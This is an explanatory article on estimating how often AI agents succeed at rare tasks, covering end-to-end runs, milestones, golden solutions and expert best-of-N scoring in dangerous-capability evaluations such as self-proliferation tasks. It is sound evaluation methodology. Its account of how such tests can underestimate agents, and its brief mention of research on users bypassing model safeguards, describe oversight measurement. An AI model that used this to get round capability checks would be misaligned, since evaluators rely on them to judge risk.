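# Expert best-of-N: measuring how much help an AI agent needs, and what that says about its chance of succeeding alone

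## What is being estimated, and why repeated trials fail when success is rare

Expert best-of-N is a procedure for testing an AI agent on a task that it almost never completes. At each step, the agent's language model proposes several actions, a human expert picks one that makes progress towards the goal, and the run continues from there. The evaluator converts the amount of picking into "bits" of help, and the bits into an estimate of how often the agent would complete the task alone. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the procedure in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, as one of several ways to estimate a model's chance of succeeding at tasks in persuasion, deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about itself.

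Evaluators want such numbers because some tasks are dangerous enough that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success matters. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason. Agent tasks take many steps, so a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly increase the success rate on the whole task. If all 50 steps of a task must go right, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step completes the task 0.5% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable completes it 36% of the time. So an agent that fails all of its test runs may need only a modest improvement to succeed regularly.

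### What the probability belongs to

An AI agent is a language model plus software, called scaffolding or a harness. The software prompts the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it outputs, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms for testing agents. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt.

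Success probability is the chance that a given agent, with fixed tools, settings and budget, completes a task unaided in one attempt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write it as an expected value. Let y be the full record of an attempt at task x, and let r(x, y) equal 1 if the grader passes the attempt and 0 if it does not. Then

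p(x) = E[r(x, y)],

where the average runs over all the records that this agent could produce on this task. For one task and one agent, p is a fixed number that nobody knows. Repeating the attempt changes the outcome but leaves p where it was.

The word "fixed" carries a lot of weight here, because small changes around the model can move the result a long way. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI had changed two things: the harness now kept the model's earlier private reasoning, and it summarised old messages where it had previously deleted them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for a single model under two harnesses. Within the plainer harness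 the score was 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. (These scores measure how economically an agent plays compared with people, so they are not success probabilities, but the same settings would move a success probability too.)

The chance of success also depends on the agent's budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports full success in 3 of 10 attempts, with performance still rising at the token limit. So 3 in 10 is an estimate for that budget, and a larger budget would probably give a higher one. In their own experiments, Højmark and colleagues allowed agents 30 messages, limited each model response to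 1,024 tokens, and counted running out of messages as failure.

The grader is also part of what defines the success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". An Anthropic researcher found the faults, and the score rose to 95% with corrected grading and a less restrictive scaffold.

Elicitation means using prompting, tools, selection or training to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it a Python interpreter for a task full of arithmetic. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several other examples and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An end-to-end test with poor elicitation can therefore give a good estimate for the agent tested but badly underestimate what a skilled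 user could get out of the same model.

One technique on AISI's list is to generate several candidate responses and choose the best. If a program chooses, it is part of the agent, and the agent's success probability should include its effect. If a human expert chooses instead, the test measures the agent and the expert together. The difficulty with expert best-of-N is inferring from their combined performance how the agent would perform alone.

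### Counting successes

The obvious way to estimate p, called the end-to-end method, is to run the whole task n times and take the share of successes. This estimate is unbiased and requires no theory of how the agent solves the task.

An estimator's bias is its average over many repetitions of the experiment minus the true value. If p is 0.3, one batch of ten runs may give 0.2 and the next 0.5, but the average over many batches is 0.3, so the estimate is unbiased. Variance measures the scatter between batches, and for the end-to-end method it equals p(1 − p)/n. An estimator with no variance can still be biased, since one that always returned zero would have a bias of −0.3 in this example.

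A method is well calibrated if its estimated probabilities are close to the observed success rates. If it estimates a 20% chance of success on each of several tasks, the agent should complete about a fifth of its attempts at them. Højmark and colleagues check calibration by plotting each method's estimates against end-to-end success rates from 100 runs on each of ten tasks. The points for a well-calibrated method lie close to the diagonal.

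When success is fairly common, a handful of runs is informative. Three successes in ten give a wide 95% interval, from about 7% to 65%, but they leave no real doubt that the capability exists. When the success probability p is small, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An agent that succeeds one time in a thousand therefore needs about a thousand attempts to succeed once, and that one success gives little information about the rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p would take about 100,000 attempts.

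In practice an evaluator usually stops long before that, with no successes at all. What such a result permits follows from one line of arithmetic. An agent with success probability p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p | The approximation 3/n |
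|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ten straight failures are compatible with an agent that succeeds about one time in four, because such an agent would fail all ten attempts in one batch out of twenty. Ruling out a success probability of 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 consecutive failures. At 100 million tokens per attempt, as in AISI's network simulation, that comes to 3 trillion tokens for one task and one agent, and the trials have to be repeated after any change to the harness.

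Putting an observed success rate of 0 into the variance formula gives a standard error of 0, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish a true probability of zero. The bound also assumes that attempts are independent. If every run hits the same memory limit or inherits files from the previous run, ten failures may provide no more evidence than one. In Anthropic's experience with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many trials is most often a sign of a broken task rather than an incapable agent. To check for this, evaluators can write a correct solution by hand and confirm that the grader passes it. This shows that the task can be completed, but not how often the agent would complete it.

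### Four quantities with similar names

Because single attempts so often fail, evaluators report several other quantities that involve more than one sample. The names of these quantities are easy to confuse.

Mean success over attempts is the ordinary end-to-end estimate of p. Pass@n (many papers write pass@k) is the probability that at least one of n independent whole attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The standard way to estimate it, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), takes m attempts of which c succeeded and computes the share of all groups of n among them that contain at least one success:

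1 − C(m − c, n) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b items from a.

Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^n gives an estimate of pass@n that is biased downwards. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The attempts yield zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Direct substitution gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a mean of 0.625. The standard estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, for a mean of exactly 0.75. Direct substitution has the smaller variance, 0.14 against 0.19, so an evaluator who compared only variances would choose the biased estimator.

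Pass@n doesn't solve the problem of rare successes either. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of pass@n requires at least n attempts, so estimating pass@1,000 without bias takes at least 1,000 runs.

Best@n is the highest score among n whole attempts. It is useful when attempts can earn partial marks; with only pass or fail, it is equivalent to pass@n. *ExplorationBench* (2026), which tests whether systems can work out the hidden rules of artificial worlds, ranks them by Best@3. In its programming world, Claude Opus 5 has a Best@3 of 89.0%, a mean of 73.5% and a worst score of 49.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a Best@3 of 79.0%, a mean of 39.7% and a worst score of 6.2%, so treating its Best@3 as typical performance would overstate its mean score by a factor of about two.

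Expert best-of-N also picks the best of several samples, but a person chooses at every step within a single run, which has a far larger effect. In an invented ten-step task, the model proposes an acceptable action half the time, and any unacceptable action ends the run. The figures below are for 16 samples, used either as 16 whole attempts or as 16 proposals per step.

| Quantity | When the selection happens | Value in the example |
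|---|---|---|
| Mean success | never | 0.1% |
| Pass@16 | after 16 whole attempts | 1.6% |
| Best@16, scored by steps completed | after 16 whole attempts | 4.4 steps of 10 on average (a typical single run: 1) |
| Expert best-of-16 | at each of the ten steps | 99.98% of runs completed |

An agent that would fail 999 times in 1,000 alone almost always finishes when a flawless expert picks its actions. The procedure is therefore very good at showing what a success would look like, but the completed run is nearly worthless as evidence about unaided success until it is corrected for the expert's choices. With pass@n, the rule that combines the attempts is known exactly, so p can be recovered by algebra, but no such formula describes an expert's choices.

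### The sequence of fallbacks

Phuong and colleagues intended expert best-of-N as a fallback. They arranged four methods in order, and the evaluator moves to the next only when the current one yields no usable estimate.

The evaluator begins with end-to-end runs. If none succeeds, the evaluator divides the task into predefined intermediate results, called milestones, and multiplies the estimated chances of reaching each one from the one before. If the agent never reaches a milestone, the expert picks among sampled actions for that stretch. If expert best-of-N also fails, which happens when no sampled action is useful, the evaluator takes a golden solution, which is a correct solution written by a human, and computes the probability that the model would have written it.

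Each fallback gives an estimate where the previous method gave none, but it relies on a stronger assumption. End-to-end runs require independent attempts and a sound grader. Milestones also require every successful run to pass through the same checkpoints in the same order. Expert best-of-N needs a rule for turning a person's choices into probabilities, and the procedure does not guarantee that the rule is right.

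The golden-solution estimate requires no successful run and no sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, so the evaluator can feed it the golden solution and read off the probability of each token in turn. Multiplying these over all the tokens of the solution's actions, including any written reasoning, gives

p_golden = P(x₁ | c₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, c₂) × … ,

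where the x's are the action tokens and the c's stand for the rest of the context, such as instructions and tool outputs. The evaluator does not multiply in the probability of the tool outputs, which come from the environment and not from the model.

The result is a lower bound because it covers one route only. The true success probability is the sum over every sequence of actions that completes the task, and the golden solution contributes one term to that sum. The term is usually minute. A solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, comes out at about 7 in 10 billion, even though the model would agree with the human's wording at nearly every point. Rename a variable, or run two harmless commands in the other order, and the product leaves that version out. (Strictly, the bound holds only if the tools respond predictably and the evaluator reads the probabilities at the sampling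 settings that the agent uses. If a tool's response is partly a matter of luck, the probability of the recorded response belongs in the product too.)

This is also a lower bound, which is less useful for a safety decision than an upper bound. A high value would be alarming, since the agent must succeed at least that often. But a value of 7 in 10 billion is compatible both with an agent that almost never succeeds and with one that succeeds half the time by routes the human author did not write down.

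## Measuring a task in parts with milestones

The milestone method replaces one rare event with several more common ones. The evaluator marks n checkpoints along a task, M₁ to Mₙ, the last being completion itself. The chance of success is then

p = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone given that the agent has passed the first. The evaluator estimates each factor by running the agent repeatedly over that stretch alone.

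This is the chain rule of probability, which does not require the stages to be independent. Raising a per-step success rate to the power of the number of steps does require independence, which is why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats that calculation only as a baseline. Agents recover from some errors, and one error can make the next more likely. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that in tax work, a wrong classification can bias later decisions on rate and exemption. The milestone formula holds under this kind of dependence, provided that each factor describes the agent in the state it would actually be in on reaching that stage, and that every successful run passes all the milestones in the given order.

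### Starting an agent partway through

To sample the second stage, the evaluator needs an agent that has already finished the first. Phuong and colleagues used golden solutions, which are steps written by a human, and started the agent as if it had completed the earlier steps that way. Højmark and colleagues saved each of the agent's own runs that passed a milestone, along with the number of messages it had left, and began every trial of the next stage from a random one of these runs.

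A golden solution is available even when the agent never passes the earlier stage, so it suits very hard tasks. But it places the agent in a state that the agent might never have produced. The next stage may be easier than it would be after the agent's own work, because the human work is tidy, or harder, because the approach is unfamiliar. The solution also has to stay secret. UK Government BEIS's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public re-implementation of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, keeps the solutions in an encrypted archive so that they do not end up in training data.

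The material an evaluator carries forward can affect performance on the next stage even when it is logically unrelated to that stage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, paired unrelated mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time without the first in their context, 57.2% with the first problem's answer included, and 58.3% with its reasoning as well. The instructions also differed between the three prompts, so the context may not explain the whole gap. Still, evaluators have to make similar choices about wording and content when they prepare a starting state.

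Golden solutions can also hide a common cause of success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. For example, suppose an agent reads the instructions correctly in one run out of twenty, and the correct reading then carries it through both milestones. Its true success rate is 1/20. An agent that starts the second milestone from a golden solution has to find the correct reading again, so it passes that milestone only one time in twenty, and multiplying the pass rates for the two milestones gives 1/400.

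Saved runs avoid this problem as long as the saved transcript preserves whatever made the run succeed. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, they give the right average for successes that follow the milestones. But there may be very few saved runs. Suppose half of an agent's passing runs leave it with a 10% chance of passing the next stage and the other half leave it with no chance. If 100 trials of that stage all start from the same five saved runs, the variance of the estimate is about double what it would be if each trial started from a different passing run.

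This happened in the hardest of the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues tested, in which GPT-3.5 had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 trials passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality work, and the resulting estimate for the whole task was 0.1%. A golden solution for the first milestone raised that estimate to 4.3%, which implies that the chance of passing the second milestone rose from around 1% to more than half.

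In end-to-end testing, only one of 100 runs succeeded, passing every milestone, which is too little evidence to tell which estimate was closer. An agent with a true success rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in about one of every ten batches of 100 runs, and an agent with a true rate of 4.3% would succeed at most once in about one of every fifteen.

Poor starting states matter because agents seldom repair them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use agents resumed work from states left by their own failed runs, without being told anything was wrong. Kimi K3 completed 66.9% of tasks within three attempts from a clean start, but recognised at most 18.5% of the errors it inherited. Two runs can therefore pass the same milestone check and still have very different chances of finishing the task. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) therefore measures separately how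 often an agent reaches a state two actions from the goal and how often it finishes from there, and records which agent produced the states.

### How much splitting the task saves

Suppose an agent has a 1/20 chance of passing each of a task's two milestones, so that it completes the whole task one time in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, 95 on average fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. The evaluator sees no complete success in 78% of such batches. With 100 trials of each milestone, the chance of estimating the agent's success rate as zero is only 1.2%. If each milestone takes half the work, the two designs require about the same total work.

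The variances follow from the formula p(1 − p)/n. For the end-to-end estimate,

(1/400)(399/400)/100 ≈ 24.9 × 10⁻⁶.

Each milestone estimate has mean m = 0.05 and variance v = 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.000475. If the two estimates A and B are independent, the variance of their product is

Var(AB) = m²v + m²v + v² ≈ 2.60 × 10⁻⁶.

The ratio is about 9.6, and simulations of the example give about 9.5. In their appendix, Højmark and colleagues use a formula without the last term, v², which gives a ratio of 10.5. The omission makes little difference here, and their general claim that splitting a task never increases the variance also holds with the exact formula. A more important qualification is that the saving would fall to about fivefold if the evaluator could stop end-to-end runs as soon as they failed the first milestone, because the same budget would then cover almost twice as many of them.

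Each additional milestone helps less than the one before. In the table, the overall success rate is fixed at 1/400, each milestone gets 100 trials, the stages are equally hard, and the estimates are independent.

| Milestones | Chance of passing each | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
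| 16 | 69% | 27% |

### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that should have favoured the method, since each subtask depended on the result of the one before. In the scavenger hunt, for example, the agent solves a puzzle in each of a series of folders to find the next file. They adapted several of the tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. In addition to the 100 end-to-end runs per task, each agent made 100 trials per milestone. The prompt was the same for both and told the agent to submit an answer at each milestone.

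The researchers then graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under idealised grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and for the final answer. Under outcome-based grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Model | Milestones | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | End-to-end, every milestone in order | End-to-end, final answer only |
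|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% |
| Debugging program | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% |
| Double then double | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | GPT-4o | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
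| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |

Under idealised grading the estimates fit well. Nine of the ten observed rates lie within the 97.5% intervals, and the exception is the agent script task with its seven poor starts. This supports the arithmetic, but it is only weak evidence about golden solutions. The chain rule more or less guarantees a good fit when the trials start from the agent's own successes and the grader requires the milestones.

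With only the final answer counted, all ten estimates are too low and seven of the observed rates lie above the intervals. Two of these seven misses, for marathon pace and Collatz sequence, are small enough to be sampling noise in the end-to-end rates. The misses on scavenger hunt and freon volume are not, at 40 and 35 percentage points. (Expert best-of-N did far worse on the same tasks.)

The upper limits can also be too low. For the scavenger hunt, the limit was 47.7%, but the agent found the right answer in 79% of runs. More trials would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

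The method is meant for tasks where success is rare, but the ten tasks provide little evidence about such cases. Only one task, agent script, had a success rate below 20%. The estimate for that task was too low by a factor of 30, although the observed rate rests on three successes.

### Successes that bypass the milestones

The cause of the bias is easiest to see by dividing the successful runs into two groups:

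p = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success by any other route).

The milestone method estimates only the first term. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had submitted every milestone correctly and in order. The other 33 successes belong to the second term, which the method leaves out.

Runs can depart from the milestones in several ways. Some do them in another order. In Phuong and colleagues' "Build product" task, an agent could install Flask, a web framework, before signing up for a recipe service, although the milestones list the sign-up first. Some runs skip a step, as when a model guessed the output of a long program without running it. Others take a route that nobody foresaw. One mathematics problem had a milestone in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

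The milestone estimate also leaves out lucky guesses. One subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing correctly. If the agent fails those milestones in 60% of runs, guessing adds five percentage points to its chance of passing the subtask.

Milestones work best when a task's steps must happen in a fixed order. The usual example is the Bitcoin wallet task, in which the agent downloads the software, creates a wallet and generates an address. An agent can hardly generate an address from a wallet it has not created. Even so, a good programmer can compute a valid key and address in a short script without wallet software, so whether downloading the software is necessary depends on how the task defines a wallet. Milestones suit open-ended tasks much less well. An agent asked to fix several bugs can start with any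 of them, and one asked to build a website can choose among dozens of frameworks.

Milestone results also show where an agent fails, even if they are not multiplied together. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which tests agents on security tasks, the checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly never got far enough to have any information to reuse, which is why it had seemed poor at reusing information.

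### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are old models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the exact test on current ones. The closest is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long workflows in which an agent sends requests to web services. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on individual subtasks and on chains of up to 20 of them, then compared success on each chain with the product of the success rates on its subtasks.

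For chains of two subtasks, the product and the observed rate agreed to within 0.1 percentage points. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. These figures exclude two sets of tasks whose longest chains no model could complete. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%, but the product still underestimates it, as in 2024.

Wan and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the grader checked only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depended on, so an agent could skip the rest. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain needed 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Second, success was correlated within a run, so a model that handled the early parts of a workflow tended to handle the later ones. Fixed success rates for standalone subtasks miss that correlation, but starting each stage from the agent's own successful runs would capture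 at least some of it.

Newer models also recover from failed intermediate work. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems, Claude Opus 4.6 produced neither a correct plan nor correct component functions for 22 tasks, yet it passed three of them end to end. A milestone estimate that required both would have been zero for all 22. If agents get better at correcting mistakes and finding their own approaches, a larger share of their successes should bypass the milestones, and the method will become less accurate on the models that evaluators most want to test.

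### Subset simulation

Engineers have used the same decomposition for decades. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, estimates the probability of structural or system failures that are too rare to simulate directly. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies it to power grids. A margin measures how far each simulated grid is from instability, and the grid fails when the margin reaches zero.

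The evaluator simulates a batch of random conditions and sets the first threshold so that, say, the worst tenth fall below it. The evaluator then uses these to generate new conditions that are also below the threshold, lowers the threshold to separate out the worst tenth of those, and repeats until the threshold reaches zero. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 this way takes about four levels of one tenth each, and each level needs only a modest batch.

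Subset simulation differs from the milestone method in two ways. First, it generates new conditions by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to existing samples and accepts or rejects each change so that the results follow the right distribution. The new samples resemble the ones they came from, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes this dependence as a drawback of the method. Højmark and colleagues instead reused successful runs and let the agent's randomness vary what came next. This is closer to multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that copies promising partial runs of a random process.

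The more important difference is that the engineers' levels are nested. A grid whose margin has fallen to zero must also be below every higher threshold, so no failure can skip a level. But an agent may reach the right final answer without passing the third milestone, or may pass the third before the second.

Some researchers have applied the original technique to language models where a numerical score supplies nested levels. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour at increasing levels of severity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which discards the samples below each threshold and copies the rest. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on these methods to estimate how likely users are to bypass a model's safeguards. An agent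 task would need a progress score whose levels every successful run must pass through, and nobody has a convincing one for open-ended work. Højmark and colleagues therefore point to other rare-event methods, such as weighted ensemble sampling, for tasks that do not break down into milestones.

### When every trial fails

Multiplying raw success rates gives zero if the agent fails every trial of even one milestone. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a Bayesian calculation. They started with a uniform prior for each milestone, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updated it on ten trials, and reported an upper bound that the product had only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all 40 trials, and the reported bound on success was below 1 in 2,700.

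That is a strong claim to get from 40 failures. Forty failed attempts at a whole task would give a 97.5% upper bound of 8.8%. If the same 40 failures are split among four milestones, the highest success rate that all four could share is also 8.8%, which gives 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, for the whole task. (This is lower than the Bayesian figure because it answers a different question and uses no prior.) The whole improvement comes from assuming that the agent must pass the four milestones in turn and that the prepared starting states are representative. If a single insight would get the agent past all four, the true rate could be close to 8.8%.

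The bound also covers only one attempt at the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can certify at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they can certify only 10. An agent that can save its work and try again is therefore far more likely to finish than the single-attempt bound implies, and it is impossible to tell from the 40 failures whether the tested agent can do this.

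Failures also don't show how close the agent came, because a run that needed one small correction counts the same as a run that made no sense. In Phuong and colleagues' protocol, a human expert steps in after ten failures at a milestone.

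## How expert best-of-N works, step by step

After ten failed runs at a milestone, the evaluator restarts the agent at that milestone, and the expert now chooses which of the model's actions to send to the tools.

An agent with a pass rate as high as one in four can still fail all ten runs, so whether a milestone reaches the expert is partly luck. A single success would give an ordinary estimate of around 10%, whereas the estimate derived from the expert's choices may be hundreds of times smaller.

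### One guided run

A guided run repeats the following cycle until the agent passes the milestone or the run fails.

1. The software sends the model its usual prompt, with the task and everything that has happened so far, and samples 16 possible next actions.
2. It removes duplicates.
3. It sorts the remaining actions by the probability that the model assigned to each, most probable first.
4. The expert reads down the list and takes the first action that seems to make progress towards the goal.
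5. The software carries out this action, adds the result to the transcript, and records the action's position in the list. This position, counted from one, is the index.

An action here means the model's whole message, including any reasoning it writes before the command. All 16 samples start from the same transcript, and only the chosen sample becomes part of it, so the next prompt reads as though the model had picked that action itself.

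The samples have to differ to give the expert a choice. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Højmark and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which draws actions from the model's unmodified distribution. At a temperature near zero, all 16 samples would be almost identical, and removing duplicates might leave the expert with only one option.

Removing duplicates gives each position a different option, but it also discards how often each option was sampled. A command that appears in 12 of the 16 samples takes up one line, just like a command that appears once. If the software merges only identical texts, a bad idea in three wordings still takes up three lines and can push a good action down the list.

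The sorting uses joint probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the action, so longer actions tend to rank lower. A 20-token action with a probability of 0.9 per token has a joint probability of about 12%. A 60-token action with 0.95 per token has a joint probability of about 5%, so it ranks below the shorter one even though the model was more certain of each token. The index therefore depends partly on how long the model's actions are.

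The expert judges an action before seeing its result, so the choice may turn out badly. In the test by Højmark and colleagues, a guided run failed if the agent submitted a wrong answer or ran out of messages. They guided the agent through each entire task, rather than a single milestone, and did this three times per task.

### Selecting, but not writing

The expert may select an action but may not write one, edit a command, combine two candidates or add a hint, because the index would then no longer measure all the help. Suppose the agent needs an obscure command-line option that none of the 16 samples includes. If the expert types it in, the expert has supplied the decisive knowledge, and the evaluator can't measure that help because the new command has no position in the list.

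Sometimes none of the sampled actions is acceptable. In Højmark and colleagues' written protocol, the expert selects an action at every step and has no option to reject the whole list. In Phuong and colleagues' sequence of methods, the evaluator then abandons the guided run and scores a golden solution instead.

Drawing another 16 samples can be reasonable, but the evaluator then has to merge the two batches, sort them again and record the chosen action's position in the combined list. If the evaluator discarded the first batch and the expert took the top action from the second, the recorded index would be 1, as if the step had been easy.

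### The version in Inspect Evals

A public version of the procedure appeared in *Inspect Evals*, a collection of tests for language models that UK AISI built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection includes ten of Phuong and colleagues' self-proliferation tasks, which test the skills an agent would need to spread and support itself without human help. The tasks are setting up email, installing a language model, installing a web agent, operating a Bitcoin wallet, tracking an employee, building a product, getting a celebrity endorsement, making a model run more efficiently, distilling a model (training a smaller one to imitate it) and implementing a research paper.

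The documentation from UK Government BEIS describes a guided mode that ran one milestone at a time, with the same configuration as the ordinary milestone tests. By default it sampled 16 actions, the number in Phuong and colleagues' paper. It also gave the model up to three retries to produce a response in the required format, because the software could only rank responses it could parse. These retries are a small source of help that isn't included in the count of bits. If the agent would get no retries when working alone, it would fail in some cases where the guided run let it try again.

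By default, a human must approve every action in every mode, including the unguided ones. The agent has unrestricted access to the web and local files, so it could send spam, download something malicious or delete files. An evaluator who trusts the model can turn on automatic approval for particular tools, such as the command line.

The approver judges whether an action is safe to carry out, while the expert judges whether it makes progress. An action may be an effective next step but unsafe on a live network. If the expert skips the agent's first choice for safety and takes the fourth action instead, the index will be 4, even though the agent alone would have made progress with its first choice. An evaluator should log such refusals separately, or the agent will look less capable than it is.

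The maintainers removed the guided mode from the collection because it was broken, according to the newer documentation from UK Government BEIS. They don't specify the fault, and they invite readers to restore the mode from the project's version history. The index page of UK AISI's collection still lists expert best-of-N as a supported mode, but only the end-to-end and milestone modes remain.

### Why guidance brings out rare behaviour

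Suppose a milestone takes five steps, 5% of the model's proposed actions are acceptable at each step, and any unacceptable action ends the run. An unaided run passes all five steps with probability

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. With 16 independent samples, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If the expert always recognises an acceptable action, the chance of passing all five steps is

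(1 − 0.95¹⁶)⁵ ≈ 5.5%.

Sampling 16 actions per step takes at most 16 times as much compute as sampling one, but it makes success about 176,000 times more likely. The gain is so large because guidance raises the chance of passing each step by a factor of about 11, and these factors multiply over five steps. To see one complete success, an evaluator would have to sample about 3.4 million actions without an expert, but only about 625 with one.

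The number of samples makes a large difference:

| Samples per step | Chance that at least one is acceptable | Chance of passing all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 56% | 5.5% |
| 32 | 81% | 34% |
| 64 | 96% | 83% |

Having an expert choose among N sampled actions can raise the chance of passing a step by at most a factor of N. If only 1% of actions are acceptable, 16 samples per step raise the chance of passing all five steps from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 14,000, so the evaluator would still almost never see a success. If the model never proposes an acceptable action at some step, no number of samples will help.

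A guided run shows where the agent gets stuck in more detail than milestone results do, down to the individual step. Of two agents that each failed ten times, one may need the expert's help only with the first step and then handle the rest easily, while the other needs help at every step.

### From the expert's choices to bits

After a guided run, the evaluator has a list of positions to convert into an amount of help. Phuong and colleagues treat each choice as a message. Suppose the expert and the agent have identical copies of the sorted list, and the expert must tell the agent which action to take using only zeros and ones. The number of digits needed measures how much information the expert supplies.

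That number depends on which positions the two of them expect. A good code gives shorter codewords to more likely positions. By a standard result of information theory, the ideal code length for a position with prior probability q is −log₂ q bits. So a position with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3.

The prior that Phuong and colleagues chose gives position i a probability of

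q(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)),

which makes the charge for choosing it

−log₂ q(i) = log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

The evaluator applies the same prior at every step, for every model and task. Under this prior, the expert takes the first action half the time, the second a sixth of the time, the third a twelfth of the time, and so on.

These probabilities sum to one over an endless list, as a prior's should. Each term splits into a difference, 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so the sum of the first N terms is

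(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/N − 1/(N + 1)) = 1 − 1/(N + 1).

The middle terms cancel, and the sum approaches one as N grows. With only 16 positions, the sum is 16/17, because the prior assigns the remaining 1/17 to positions past the 16th, which don't exist. Rescaling the prior to fit 16 positions would lower every charge by about 0.09 bits, which is negligible over five steps but adds up to almost 9 bits over a hundred.

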